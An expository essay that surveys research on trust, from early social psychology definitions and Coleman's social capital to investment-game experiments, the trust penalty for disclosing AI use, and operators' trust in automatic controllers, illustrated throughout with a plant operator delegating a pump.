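# Trust, Social Capital and Delegation Between Humans and Autonomous Agents

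## How social psychology came to define trust, 1958 to 1998

Trust is the attitude that another party will help one reach a goal, held when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose if the other party fails. It lets people divide work, lend money and take advice without checking everything for themselves. Social psychologists began running experiments on trust in the 1950s, and management scholars built on their work in the 1990s. Engineers who study how people use automatic equipment have since borrowed from both, so research on machines now uses definitions written with couples, strangers and office managers in mind.

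An operator in a process plant has to keep the liquid in a tank between two marks. A pump feeds the tank. If it runs too slowly, the batch spoils, and if it runs too fast, the tank overflows. The operator can set the pump by hand, ask a second operator to look after it, or switch it to an automatic controller. Delegation is handing over the pump with some say in how to run it. The operator is then the trustor, and the colleague or the controller is the trustee. She makes herself vulnerable because a mistake at the pump could now ruin her batch. Reliance refers only to her behaviour, which is leaving the pump alone and getting on with something else.

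She can rely on the controller without trusting it. With three alarms ringing and no hands free, she may leave the pump to a controller she thinks is poor. Trustworthiness is a property of the trustee. It is whatever would make trust in the colleague well placed, such as his skill with the valve, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone trusts him. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, point out that people distrust some who deserve trust and trust some who do not. They also reviewed 172 papers on responsible AI that discussed trust, and found that authors often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably.

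### Early definitions, 1958 to 1985

In 1958 the American psychologist Morton Deutsch looked for the word "trust" in the indexes of half a dozen leading social psychology textbooks and did not find it. He wrote that, as far as he knew, his research was the first attempt to study trust by experiment.

By his definition, a person trusts that an event will happen if she expects it and the expectation leads her to do something that will hurt more if she is wrong than it will help if she is right. Suppose the operator gains *G* (a free quarter of an hour) if her colleague runs the pump well and loses *L* (the batch) if he does not, and she puts the chance that he does well at *p*. She gains on average by handing over the pump when *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). Whenever *L* is bigger than *G*, that threshold is above one half, so she needs to be confident rather than just hopeful.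 If the batch is worth nine times as much to her as the quarter of an hour, the threshold is 90%. She can therefore think well of her colleague and still keep the pump. *Trust and Social Categories* (Orbell, 1994) treats trusting behaviour as the product of such a calculation, so that a person with a high level of trust may act distrustfully because an error would do too much harm.

Deutsch's experiment used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Trust*, Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa's teaching chapter on the classic studies, explains the game with two arrested suspects. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves six. If only one confesses, he goes free and his partner serves ten. Deutsch could read staying silent, the cooperative choice, as trust because it exposes the player to the ten-year sentence.

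He gave each participant one of three motives. He told the cooperative group to treat the other player's welfare as equal in importance to their own, the self-interested group to care only for themselves, and the competitive group to do well for themselves and also to beat the other player. He predicted that the cooperative players would trust each other and the competitive players would not. He thought self-interested players might trust if they knew how the other was going to play. In the cooperative group, 89% trusted one another, compared with 12.5% in the competitive group.

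The gap is enormous, but it is hard to say how much of it reflects trust. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa note that Deutsch gave the instructions orally and reported no check that participants had adopted the motive. Even if they had, they would have had reason to cooperate without trusting their partners. Take a suspect who minds his partner's years in prison as much as his own. If the partner stays silent, the suspect's silence means two years in total for the pair, and his confession means ten. If the partner confesses, the totals are ten and twelve. Silence is better either way, so the suspect does not need to expect anything of his partner. A suspect who wants to come out ahead of his partner has an equally good reason to confess every time. These prison terms come from the teaching example, not Deutsch's laboratory, but the reasoning holds for any payoffs in which each defection lowers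 the pair's total. The 89% could therefore measure obedience to the instruction to care about the partner rather than trust.

Researchers kept using the game anyway. In *War Hawks and Peace Doves* (1965), Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues still called the cooperative choice trust and the defecting choice suspicion. Orbell gives good reasons for the game's appeal: both players are vulnerable, and each is tempted to defect, which gives the other grounds for doubt.

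Julian Rotter shifted the focus from choices in a game to differences between people. In 1967 he defined interpersonal trust as an expectancy that one can rely on the word, promise or statement of another person or group, and he built the Interpersonal Trust Scale, a questionnaire, to measure it. One item states that it is better to be cautious with strangers until they have given evidence of being trustworthy, and another that parents can usually be relied on to keep their promises. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, noticed that the definition and the scale do not quite match, since the definition seems to concern a particular speaker while the items ask about people in general. A high score on Rotter's scale suggests that the plant operator will hand the pump to a newcomer sooner than most people would, but it does not show which of two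 colleagues she would choose. In 1980 Larzelere and Huston introduced a Dyadic Trust Scale to measure trust in one specific person separately from trust in people in general. Rotter's emphasis on promises is also hard to apply to the automatic controller, which makes none.

In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber split the expectation into two parts, both of which Lee and See quote in *Trust in automation*. The first is that a person will perform a role with technical competence. The second is that the person will fulfill a fiduciary duty, a moral obligation to put someone else's interests above his own. A colleague who knows the pump thoroughly but would hide an overflow to save face meets only the first expectation. The distinction matters in practice because training will help a clumsy colleague but not a dishonest one.

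In 1985 Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied romantic couples, tied trust to the subjective probability that a person assigns to future events, and divided it into predictability, dependability and faith. The operator may know from long habit that her colleague checks the tank every ten minutes, but she has little more than faith that he would stay with it during a fault neither of them has seen. Predictability alone is not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Nobody will risk telling him anything, because everyone can predict what he will do.

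### The model of Mayer, Davis and Schoorman

The model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995 came out of management research. American firms were then moving towards self-managed teams (27% of companies were introducing them in some part of the business, according to a survey the three cite). These teams had no supervisor to watch them, so firms had to rely on trust instead. The three thought earlier writers had confused trust with its causes and consequences, and had left the role of risk unclear.

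Trust, on their definition, is one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, and it holds "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The trustor may still be able to monitor the other party, as when the operator has a level gauge in front of her. But if she will let her colleague run the pump only while she can see the gauge and take over within seconds, she is showing very little trust in her colleague.

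Much of the paper distinguishes trust from related concepts. People can cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with someone he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play, and the plant operator may leave the pump to a careless colleague because a safety cut-out will stop it before the tank overflows. Neither has much to lose. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from confidence, drawing on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People who leave home every morning without a weapon, and never think about it, are confident, whereas trust involves considering the alternatives, seeing that one could be let down, and going ahead.

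#### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues tabulated 23 earlier accounts of what makes a trustee seem trustworthy, which listed from one to ten qualities each, and reduced them to three qualities.

Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a specific domain. Skill in one domain may not carry over to another, so a superb technician may be the wrong person to telephone an important customer.

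Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any selfish profit motive. It implies that the trustee is attached to her in particular, as a mentor is to a protégé.

Integrity is the trustor's perception that the trustee keeps to a set of principles the trustor finds acceptable. The principles have to be acceptable because someone who consistently put profit above everything else would be highly principled in a sense, but most trustors would not see that person as having integrity. Mayer and colleagues point out in a footnote that Aristotle gave a similar list in the *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's standing depends on intelligence, character and goodwill.

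All three are perceptions, and they can vary independently. A mentor with excellent skills and a spotless reputation may feel no attachment to the junior employee, who will then hesitate to confess a mistake to him. A kind mentor with no skill may damage a career. A serious lack of any one quality can undermine trust, though Mayer and colleagues do not claim that all three must be high. They describe a capable manager who treats other people dishonestly but looks after one favourite. He has been good to her so far, but she has good reason to worry that he will treat her dishonestly too. They do not settle whether she should trust him, and say that it depends partly on her.

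That dependence on the trustor is the fourth ingredient, which they call propensity to trust. It is the stable, general willingness to trust that Rotter's scale had picked up, and it varies with personality, upbringing and culture. It matters most before the trustor knows anything about the trustee, and afterwards it can strengthen the effect of what she learns. In symbols, their second proposition is

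*T* = *f*(*A*, *B*, *I*, *P*),

where *T* is trust in a given trustee, *A*, *B* and *I* are his perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and *P* is the trustor's propensity. They do not specify the function *f*. They do say how the weights should shift with time. Integrity should count most early on, because a newcomer's reputation arrives through third parties before he does. Benevolence towards the trustor takes longer to judge and should count for more as the relationship grows.

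#### Perceived risk and feedback from outcomes

A trustor who is willing to take a risk can lose something only by acting on that willingness. Mayer and colleagues call this act "risk taking in relationship". The term excludes risks that don't make the trustor vulnerable to another party, so a farmer who plants a crop and takes a chance on rain is not trusting the weather.

The trustor takes a risk when her trust exceeds the threshold set by perceived risk, which they define as her beliefs about likely gains and losses apart from anything to do with this particular trustee. The outcome then changes her view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity, and so changes her trust the next time.

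The pump example illustrates the whole model. When a new colleague starts on Monday, the operator can rely only on her own propensity to trust, which is moderate, so she keeps the pump. By Wednesday two people have told her that he records his own mistakes in the log, which raises her estimate of his integrity, and she has watched him handle a similar valve, which raises her estimate of his ability. The tank holds rinsing water that day and a spill would be easy to clean up, so her trust is high enough for her to hand over the pump. On Thursday the tank holds solvent. Her opinion of him has not changed, but she perceives more risk and takes the pump back. An observer who recorded only who held the pump would wrongly conclude that she had stopped trusting him.

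If Wednesday's tank had overflowed, the effect on the operator's trust would have depended on the cause. If her colleague did not know that the valve sticks, she would lower her estimate of his ability with this pump but have no reason to stop believing what he writes in the log. If he saw the level rising and went to lunch, she would lose much more trust in him. Routing the feedback through the three perceptions accounts for this difference. Boyle and Bonacich had suggested in 1970 that outcomes act on trust directly, in which case an overflow would have the same effect whatever its cause.

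If the colleague works under strong controls, the operator may attribute his good performance to the controls and learn little about him. Mayer and colleagues also cite Kruglanski's suggestion that an employee may take constant supervision as a sign of distrust and double-cross the supervisor when he can, which gives the supervisor a reason to keep watching.

#### How well the model stands up

Comparing trust with perceived risk requires a common scale, which Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model does not supply. Their fifth proposition is only that risk taking is some function of the two. The model also makes trusting look rather like a calculation. Baer, Sessions and colleagues (2022) complain that trust researchers have been slow to move beyond risk assessment, a focus that makes it hard to explain why an employee would want to take the risk. In their model, the employee's appetite for risk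 varies from day to day and trust varies with it, whereas the 1995 model treats the propensity to trust as a fixed trait.

Mayer and colleagues also note that their model covers only one trustor and one trustee in an organisation, with trust running one way, and that the trustee must seem to act with volition. The colleague at the pump meets that condition. The controller clearly has something like ability, but it is less clear whether it has benevolence or integrity, and philosophers still argue over whether anyone can trust such a device or merely rely on it.

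Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) list studies in which trust predicts job satisfaction, staff turnover and job performance, and others that link it to revenue and profit. These links make trust worth studying, but they cannot show that ability, benevolence and integrity are the right three grounds for trust, or that each adds something to the others. The claims about change are even harder to test, because a researcher has to follow the same pairs of people over time to find out whether benevolence matters more as the months pass, or whether a failure lowers one perception but not another. *Trust Motivation*, a later paper on the psychology of trusting, describes a shortage of such studies. It also argues that the willingness to be vulnerable has remained unexplored, even though it is central to the definition of trust.

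### Belief, attitude, intention or act

By 1998 the disciplines had produced so many definitions of trust that the *Academy of Management Review* devoted a special issue to the topic. Rousseau, Sitkin, Burt and Camerer (1998) opened it with *Not so different after all*, a search for common ground. Economists tended to see trust as calculation or as a product of institutions. Psychologists studied the minds of trustors and trustees, and sociologists studied the relationships between people. Scholars even disagreed about contracts, which some saw as a substitute for trust and others as a source of it.

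Rousseau and colleagues define trust as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability", based on favourable expectations of the other party's intentions or behaviour. For them, trust requires both risk and interdependence, meaning that one party cannot get what it wants without the other. They distinguish trust based on deterrence, calculation, a relationship or institutions, and describe it as passing through phases of building, stability and dissolution. They insist that trust is an underlying condition that can cause or result from behaviours, such as cooperating, and choices, such as taking a risk, but is not itself a behaviour or a choice.

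This is close to the definition of Mayer and colleagues, which according to Lee and See was already the most widely used. By April 2003 a citation index listed 203 references to the 1995 article, far more than for any other article on trust. But wide use of the definition did not settle what kind of thing trust is. Deutsch had included both an expectation and the resulting behaviour in his definition. Later writers defined trust as different parts of that sequence, and the choice determines what a researcher has to measure.

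| Trust as | Found in | What to record at the pump | What else could produce the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or expectation | Rotter; Barber; Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | The operator's estimate of the chance that her colleague will hold the level | An easy task that anyone could do |
| Attitude | Lee and See | Her rating of how far she trusts him with the pump | A wish to sound polite |
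| Intention | Mayer and colleagues; Rousseau and colleagues | Her answer, beforehand, on whether she would hand it over and leave the room | An answer that commits her to nothing |
| Act | Fehr | Whether she hands it over, and how often she comes back to check | Workload, lack of alternatives, a taste for gambling |

In 2004, Lee and See proposed arranging the four in a causal order, from belief to behaviour. Mayer and colleagues had already proposed measures for their own definition, using a survey for willingness and observation of real behaviour for risk taking. They suggested counting acts of monitoring and scoring them in reverse, so that each trip back to look at the tank would lower the operator's score. They expected willingness to be the hardest part to measure, because it is difficult to separate being willing to be vulnerable from actually being vulnerable.

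Economists mostly avoid that difficulty by watching what people do with money. Fehr (2009), in *On the Economics and Biology of Trust*, conceded that neither the definition nor the measurement of trust was fully settled. He defined trust as behaviour in which a person voluntarily puts resources at someone else's disposal, expecting this to serve her own goals. The standard instrument is the investment game, which Berg and colleagues published in 1995. As EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, describes it, two strangers get $10 each. The first passes any part of her money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second returns as much as he likes. If she passes all $10, he holds $40. If he then returns $15, she ends with $15 and he with $25, so both have gained. If he returns nothing, she ends with nothing. The amount she passes measures her trust, and the amount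 he returns measures his trustworthiness. Nobody learns who made which decision and the pair play only once, which removes reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons for passing money.

The design is neat but does not isolate trust. Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa describe experiments in which Bohnet and her co-workers asked people for the lowest probability of a good result at which they would give up a sure gain. In one version another player decided the result, and in the other a lottery did, with the same payoffs. People demanded a probability about 15% higher when a person decided. They seem to mind betrayal more than bad luck. Two players with identical beliefs about a stranger may therefore pass different sums, because one of them dreads betrayal more. If the same holds in the plant, the operator might require a higher probability of a good result when it depends on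 her colleague than when only a random fault could spoil it.

Questionnaires err in the other direction. Jin and colleagues found in 2025 that people in both China and the United States reported more trust than they showed in experiments, and that adding real money lowered trust in both countries, more sharply in China. Either people give the answer that sounds good when they have nothing to lose, or money makes the risk feel real. Both explanations are reasons not to treat a survey score as a prediction of behavior.

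Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, offer a way to keep both kinds of measurement. When a driver says she trusts her navigation system but then ignores its suggested route, they call the attitude she expressed "perceived trustworthiness" and reserve "trust" for the decision she reaches by weighing that attitude against perceived risk. On their scheme, asking people how far they trust a system measures only the attitude, while watching them use it measures the decision, provided that the researcher controls for outside obstacles such as a heavy workload. This is sensible advice for anyone designing an experiment, but it changes the 1995 model more than they acknowledge. Mayer and colleagues treat trust as a matter of degree and as one of the two things the trustor compares, whereas Wisniewski and colleagues treat it as the yes-or-no decision that results from the comparison.

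The distinction between trusting attitudes and trusting acts matters because the two do not move together closely enough for one to stand in for the other. In a meta-analysis, Balliet and Van Lange found that the link between trust and cooperation was stronger between individuals than between groups, but was no different whether people met once or repeatedly. The link also varied by country, with people in some countries letting their cooperation depend more on their trust in others. A model of one trustor and one trustee can represent this variation only as a difference in the trustor's propensity to trust.

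## Trust as a resource held in relationships, since 1988

When a plant operator's colleague transfers to another site, he keeps his skill with the valve. But their arrangement, in which he watches her pump and she covers his breaks, ends because it existed only between the two of them. *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (Coleman, 1988) called such arrangements social capital and treated them as a resource comparable to machinery or education. James Coleman, an American sociologist, wanted to keep the economists' assumption that people pursue their own goals but drop the assumption that they do so in isolation.

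James Coleman defined social capital by its function, as any aspect of social structure that helps the people inside it do things they could not otherwise do. Trust qualifies because a group whose members trust each other, and deserve that trust, can get more done than a similar group without it. The definition also covers harmful cases, such as firms that know each other well enough to fix prices.

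Coleman's best-known example is the wholesale diamond market in New York. A merchant would hand a bag of stones to another merchant to examine in private, with no formal insurance against the other swapping in fakes. The merchants lived in the same Brooklyn community, married into each other's families and went to the same synagogues, so a cheat risked losing his family, religious and community ties. Coleman argued that without those ties, the merchants would have needed expensive bonds and insurance, or could not have traded this way at all.

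### From a favour to a reputation

The process starts when the colleague does the operator a favour by staying an hour late to watch the pump, as he promised. She now owes him something, and Coleman compares her debt to a credit slip that he can call in later. The slip is worth having only where people usually repay. In a rotating-credit association, for example, ten friends each pay $50 into a pot every month, and a different friend takes the $500 each time. Whoever takes the first pot has paid in only $50 and could walk away with the other $450. Coleman thought such clubs could not survive in a neighbourhood where people had little reason to expect repayment.

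Repeated exchange then reduces the time spent on supervision. If the operator makes a two-minute trip to the tank every ten minutes to check on her colleague, she spends 96 minutes of an eight-hour shift on these trips. Once she is content to check every hour, she spends 16. She also no longer bothers to agree in advance who is responsible for a spoiled batch. *Social Capital and Value Creation*, a paper on networks inside firms, describes trust as a governance mechanism, meaning that it can partly replace contracts and supervisors.

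Reputation extends the arrangement to people who have never met. It requires what Coleman called closure, which means that the people who deal with a person also deal with each other. Suppose a dealer could steal stones worth $50,000 and expects $5,000 in future business from each of his trading partners. He ends up $45,000 ahead if only the victim stops dealing with him, but $50,000 behind if twenty partners hear about the theft and stop. Gossip carries the news from the first partner to the other nineteen. It also spreads good news, as when two workmates told the operator that the newcomer logs his own mistakes.

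Later work on the diamond trade shows how much the gossip depended on supporting institutions. *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage* attributes the merchants' success with credit sales to a reputation mechanism that rests on industry arbitration as well as on family and community. According to Richman, courts were little use because a buyer who refused to pay could take the stones abroad. Doing without courts meant that the trade admitted few people who lacked ethnic or family connections to existing merchants. In *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, Richman describes how trust among the merchants has eroded in recent years, along with their confidence in the arbitration system.

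### Trust across societies and inside organisations

In the 1990s, the political scientists Robert Putnam and Francis Fukuyama wrote about trust as a property of whole societies. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already suggested that a lack of mutual confidence could explain much of the world's economic backwardness. According to Sociopedia's *Social Capital*, Fukuyama's book *Trust* (1995) looks for the cultural foundations of economic success. A country is too big for everyone to gossip about everyone else, so trust on this scale has to extend to people in general. This makes it closer to what Rotter's questionnaire measured than to the bond between two diamond dealers.

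Organisation theorists went back to smaller groups. In *Social capital, intellectual capital, and the organizational advantage*, Nahapiet and Ghoshal (1998) asked why firms are good at creating and sharing knowledge, and divided social capital into three dimensions. The structural dimension is the pattern of contacts, such as who works the same shift. The cognitive dimension is shared understanding, such as both operators taking "keep an eye on it" to mean a look every ten minutes. The relational dimension, which includes trust, is the quality of the relationships people have built through past dealings. Social Capital Research, a reference site, lists four facets of the relational dimension: trust and trustworthiness, norms and sanctions, obligations and expectations, and identity and identification. If a stranger with the same training replaces the colleague on the same shift, the structural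 and cognitive dimensions stay mostly unchanged, but the relational dimension has to be built again from the start.

Some scholars object that trust is a cause or an effect of social capital and so cannot be a form of it. People may join networks because they already trust others, or they may come to trust the people they meet there. Either way, a researcher who counts trust as social capital and then reports that social capital goes with trust has found very little, because trust is part of both things being compared. Coleman's definition makes the problem worse, because under it something is social capital only if it helps people act.

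The usual reply is that causation runs both ways. Social Capital Research's *Structural, cognitive, relational social capital* describes a cycle in which shared goals strengthen trust, and trust leads to more interaction and so to more shared understanding. On this view, one dimension is also unlikely to exist without the others. That explains why the three dimensions tend to appear together, but it does not show that trust is part of the stock of social capital. A better reply is that capital can be both an effect and a cause, as a savings balance is the effect of past deposits and the cause of future interest. The objection still applies to careless measurement, because a researcher who wants to know whether contact builds trust has to measure the two separately and at different times.

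### In what sense trust is capital

Trust resembles capital in some ways. People invest in a relationship by giving up time for each other, draw on it when they need help, and can lose it through one betrayal. But unlike physical capital such as a pump, which wears out, trust can grow with use, because each time a delegated task goes well, the operator has another reason to delegate again.

The bigger difference is ownership, since neither operator can sell the understanding between them and either can end it by leaving. Coleman noticed that this discourages people from building it. A few mothers may keep up the contacts among parents that help a whole school enforce its rules. If one of them takes a full-time job, her own family may gain, but the other parents lose the contacts that depended on her, and she has little reason to consider their loss. He concluded that people create and destroy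 most social capital as a by-product of other activities, and that they create too little of it.

Coleman's evidence came from American high schools. He estimated a dropout rate of 11.8% for students who had not changed schools because of a family move since the fifth grade, 16.7% for those who had done so once and 23.1% for those who had done so twice. He read each move as breaking the ties among parents. But moving also separates children from their friends and teachers, so these figures cannot establish that losing the parents' ties caused the higher dropout rates. His comparison of schools is more persuasive. The dropout rate was 14.4% in public schools, 11.9% in other private schools and 3.4% in Catholic schools, and adjusting for students' backgrounds changed the gaps only slightly. The rate was 3.7% in eight schools of other denominations, so Catholic teaching in particular is an unlikely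 explanation. Even so, Coleman had no direct measure of whether the parents knew each other. One of his more direct measures of social capital within the family, how often students talked with their parents about personal matters, had essentially no relation to dropping out.

### What strangers do in the investment game

Players in the investment game are anonymous and meet only once, so the game lacks almost everything that Coleman thought made people trustworthy. A trustee who cares only about money keeps the whole tripled sum, and a trustor who foresees this sends nothing.

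In the experiment reported in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995), 30 of the 32 trustors sent money to their partners, according to EconPort. They sent $5.16 of their $10 on average, and five sent all of it. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing and 12 returned more than their partners had sent. Trustors who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who sent $10 got back $10.20. Across all pairs, trustors lost about 50 cents on average.

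In a second treatment, new players first read a summary of what the earlier 32 pairs had done. It showed how people like them had behaved but could not give anyone a personal reputation. Trustors sent hardly any more ($5.36), but trustees returned $6.46 on average, which turned the 50-cent loss into a gain of $1.10. The share of trustees who returned a dollar or less fell from 43% to 25%. This fits the idea that news about a group can strengthen its norms, but the evidence is weak because there were 28 pairs and the change in repayments had a p-value of 0.1.

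The basic result has held up much better. Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, changed how they presented the information and prompted players to think strategically, and were surprised that the amounts invested did not fall. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. *The determinants of trust* reports that the average trustor sent half of her money. In its own samples from six rich countries, participants sent 6 units out of 10 and returned 34% of the amount available to return.

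It is less clear why people send and return the money. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (2006) points out that trustors have lost money on average in many of these experiments, so sending it would be a bad investment if profit were their only motive. Some of what they send may be generosity. If trustees repay because they feel they owe the person who trusted them, they should return less when the sender did not choose to send the money. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, reran an earlier experiment of this kind and found no significant difference. Trustees may therefore be kind to the other player whether or not that person took a risk. Coleman's credit slips may depend on conditions that are missing in the laboratory, above all the prospect of meeting again.

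### What a machine could contribute

Coleman argued that asking for a favour helps to build social capital, because the person who asks then owes one in return. People who can manage alone, or get help from an official source, add nothing. By the same reasoning, a new operator who asks a chatbot about a sticking valve gets her answer but owes nobody a favour, and the experienced colleague who could have told her never gets to know her. This is a prediction from Coleman's theory, and it would be worth testing.

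Machines can produce behaviour that looks like reciprocity. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested three language models, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard, in trust games. Their opening moves resembled those of human players, but they diverged more from human play when they had to repay trust or play several rounds. Instructing a model to act as a selfish or an unselfish person changed its choices more than switching to a different model did. These models are now old, but the difficulty is general. A colleague who repays a favour gives some evidence of how he will behave later, whereas a model's repayment may mostly reflect its instructions, which someone else can quickly rewrite.

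The idea of obligation applies poorly to machines. A controller that runs the pump all night gives up no free time and needs no favour in return, so any credit slip would have to belong to the firm that supplies it. The controller also has no family or synagogue to lose if it breaks someone's trust. Keeping the same neighbours may not help machines cooperate much either, if the result in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* holds more widely.

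Reputation looks more promising. Thousands of plants can run copies of the same controller, so an overflow at one plant is evidence about the controllers at all the others, whereas one employee's mistake is not evidence about employees elsewhere. The supplier also risks losing customers if its controller performs badly. The weakness is that a software update may change the controller so much that earlier experience with it no longer applies.

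### When one person uses AI to deal with another

Most of the recent experiments test how trust between two people changes when one of them brings in a machine. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people play five economic games in pairs. ChatGPT could make the decisions for one member of each pair, but that person still received the money. Her partner stated what he would do if she decided for herself and what he would do if ChatGPT decided for her.

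In the trust game, 74% of participants trusted a partner who made her own decision, and 62% trusted one whose decision came from ChatGPT. They also repaid less when ChatGPT had decided to trust them (2.35 units on average, compared with 2.55), although a real person bore the loss. Letting people personalise ChatGPT to their own preferences did not reverse the drop in payoffs.

When participants did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, the drop disappeared, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. People may become suspicious only when they know they are facing an AI. Alternatively, the design may have exaggerated the gap, because asking people for separate answers for a human and an AI, side by side, encourages them to make the answers differ. In the hidden condition they gave only one answer. Participants delegated 41% of their decisions when nobody could tell, compared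 with 38% otherwise.

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona have studied how admitting to AI use affects trust. The university's own account, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that he used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Trust still fell when people were told that a human had reviewed the output, or that AI had only proofread the text. It fell further when a third party exposed the AI use.

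Schilke and Reimann (2026), in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, tried to explain the penalty. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Half saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, and they trusted him less (2.38, compared with 2.81, a medium-sized difference). Schilke and Reimann propose that readers first find the practice unusual, then conclude that the director is less committed to his job and less authentic, and so trust him less. But the experiment varied only the disclosure and measured the other steps by questionnaire, so the order of the steps is much less certain than the drop in trust. A dismissal letter is also an especially unsuitable thing to write with a chatbot, though the penalty appears in other kinds of writing too. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) report an "AI penalty"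 for messages that people wrote with AI help as well as for those that AI wrote entirely.

These results suggest that someone who thinks she is unlikely to get caught does better to keep quiet. If she is exposed, however, people may trust her colleagues less too, since Schilke and Reimann warn that the loss of trust can spread to a whole team. Coleman's problem of underinvestment therefore applies to honesty as well.

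If the trust penalty for disclosing AI use arises because readers find that use unusual, it should shrink as AI use becomes common, as Schilke and Reimann expect. Their earlier experiments give some reason for doubt, because people who knew AI well and used it often still trusted disclosers less. But people who use a chatbot every day can still find particular uses unusual, such as a boss using one to fire somebody.

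## Trust in automatic controllers, 1987 to 2002

In the 1980s, engineers began studying trust between one operator and one automatic controller. They did so because some operators refused to use controllers that worked, while others left faulty ones running until it was too late.

Lee and See mention one case of people relying too much on automation and one of people rejecting it. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. According to Lee and See, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In the paper mills that Shoshana Zuboff described in 1988, some operators rejected the automated controllers, so the mills lost part of the benefit of installing them.

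The mill operators had reasons to distrust the new systems. One told Zuboff that he used to know how a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire, and that other men went by the smell. Now he worked at a distance from the boiler, and he said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells." He had lost the evidence he had used to judge the plant, and learning to judge it from a screen would take time. Operators with some experience of computers trusted the new systems more.

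The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested in 1975 that trust might affect how people deal with automation, much as it affects how they deal with each other. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a review for European air traffic control, traces the later experiments on this idea to Neville Moray's group at Toronto, and in particular to Bonnie Muir's doctoral research.

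### Muir's theory of trust in machines

Muir built her theory, which she published in 1987 and 1994, from two accounts of trust between people. She took from Barber the expectations of competence and fiduciary duty, together with a broader one, that the natural and moral order will persist. From Rempel, Holmes and Zanna she took predictability, dependability and faith. Abbass, Petraki and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, give her formula, which applies to people and machines alike. In slightly simpler notation it is

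*T*ᵢⱼ = *E*ᵢ(*P*ₙ + *P*ₘ) + *E*ᵢ(*TCP*ⱼ) + *E*ᵢ(*FR*ⱼ),

where *T*ᵢⱼ is the trust of trustor *i* in trustee *j*, and *E*ᵢ stands for what *i* expects. *P*ₙ is the persistence of the natural order. The operator at the pump expects liquid to go on flowing downhill. *P*ₘ is the persistence of the moral order, meaning that people and computers will go on behaving decently. *TCP*ⱼ is technically competent performance, which covers expert knowledge, technical skill and everyday routine. *FR*ⱼ is fiduciary responsibility, and it matters most when the operator cannot judge the trustee's competence for herself and has to count on its doing right by her.

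The first term has no *j* in it, so it is the same for every trustee. Only the other two terms can affect the operator's choice between her colleague and the automatic controller. If she gives the controller nine out of ten for competence and two for responsibility, and her colleague six for each, the colleague wins by twelve points to eleven.

Because the formula adds its terms, a trustee scoring ten for competence and zero for responsibility would earn as much trust as one scoring five for each. Mayer and colleagues, by contrast, thought that a serious lack of any one quality could undermine trust. The formula also has no weights, and it is not obvious what units to use for an expectation about the moral order. It is more useful as a list of things to ask an operator about than as a calculation.

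Muir then combined each of Barber's expectations with Rempel's three stages. For competence, the operator first finds that the controller behaves predictably, then concludes that it is dependable by nature, and finally has faith that it will stay dependable in situations she hasn't seen. Muir expected trust in an unfamiliar machine to grow in that order, as Rempel and his co-authors had proposed for couples.

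She advised designers to help operators calibrate their trust, so that it matches what the machine can do. She wanted operators to be trained in how the automation works, see figures on its past performance, know what it will do next, and get plenty of practice with it. They should also know what level of performance is acceptable, so that they can adjust their own standards. If trust is still poorly calibrated, the designer should find out which expectation is wrong, because an operator who overrates the controller's competence needs different information from one who misunderstands its purpose.

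Muir also wanted operators, rather than the system, to decide who does which task. But Kelly and colleagues cite Toshiyuki Inagaki's argument that some emergencies unfold too fast for a person to revise her trust and act on it, and that the automation must then have the final authority.

### The milk plant experiments

Muir and Moray tested the theory on a simulated milk pasteurising plant. Jieun Lee (2020) later rebuilt the simulation in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. In her version, a pump sends raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve sorts the heated milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, and cooler milk goes back to the start. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as she can. She adjusts the heater's steam herself, but she can either type in a pump rate or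 switch the pump to automatic, which matches its rate to the flow of milk coming in.

The simulation let researchers control every fault, but it left the operator barely vulnerable. Lee paid her students 2,460 yen a session, so they apparently lost points but no money when milk burned.

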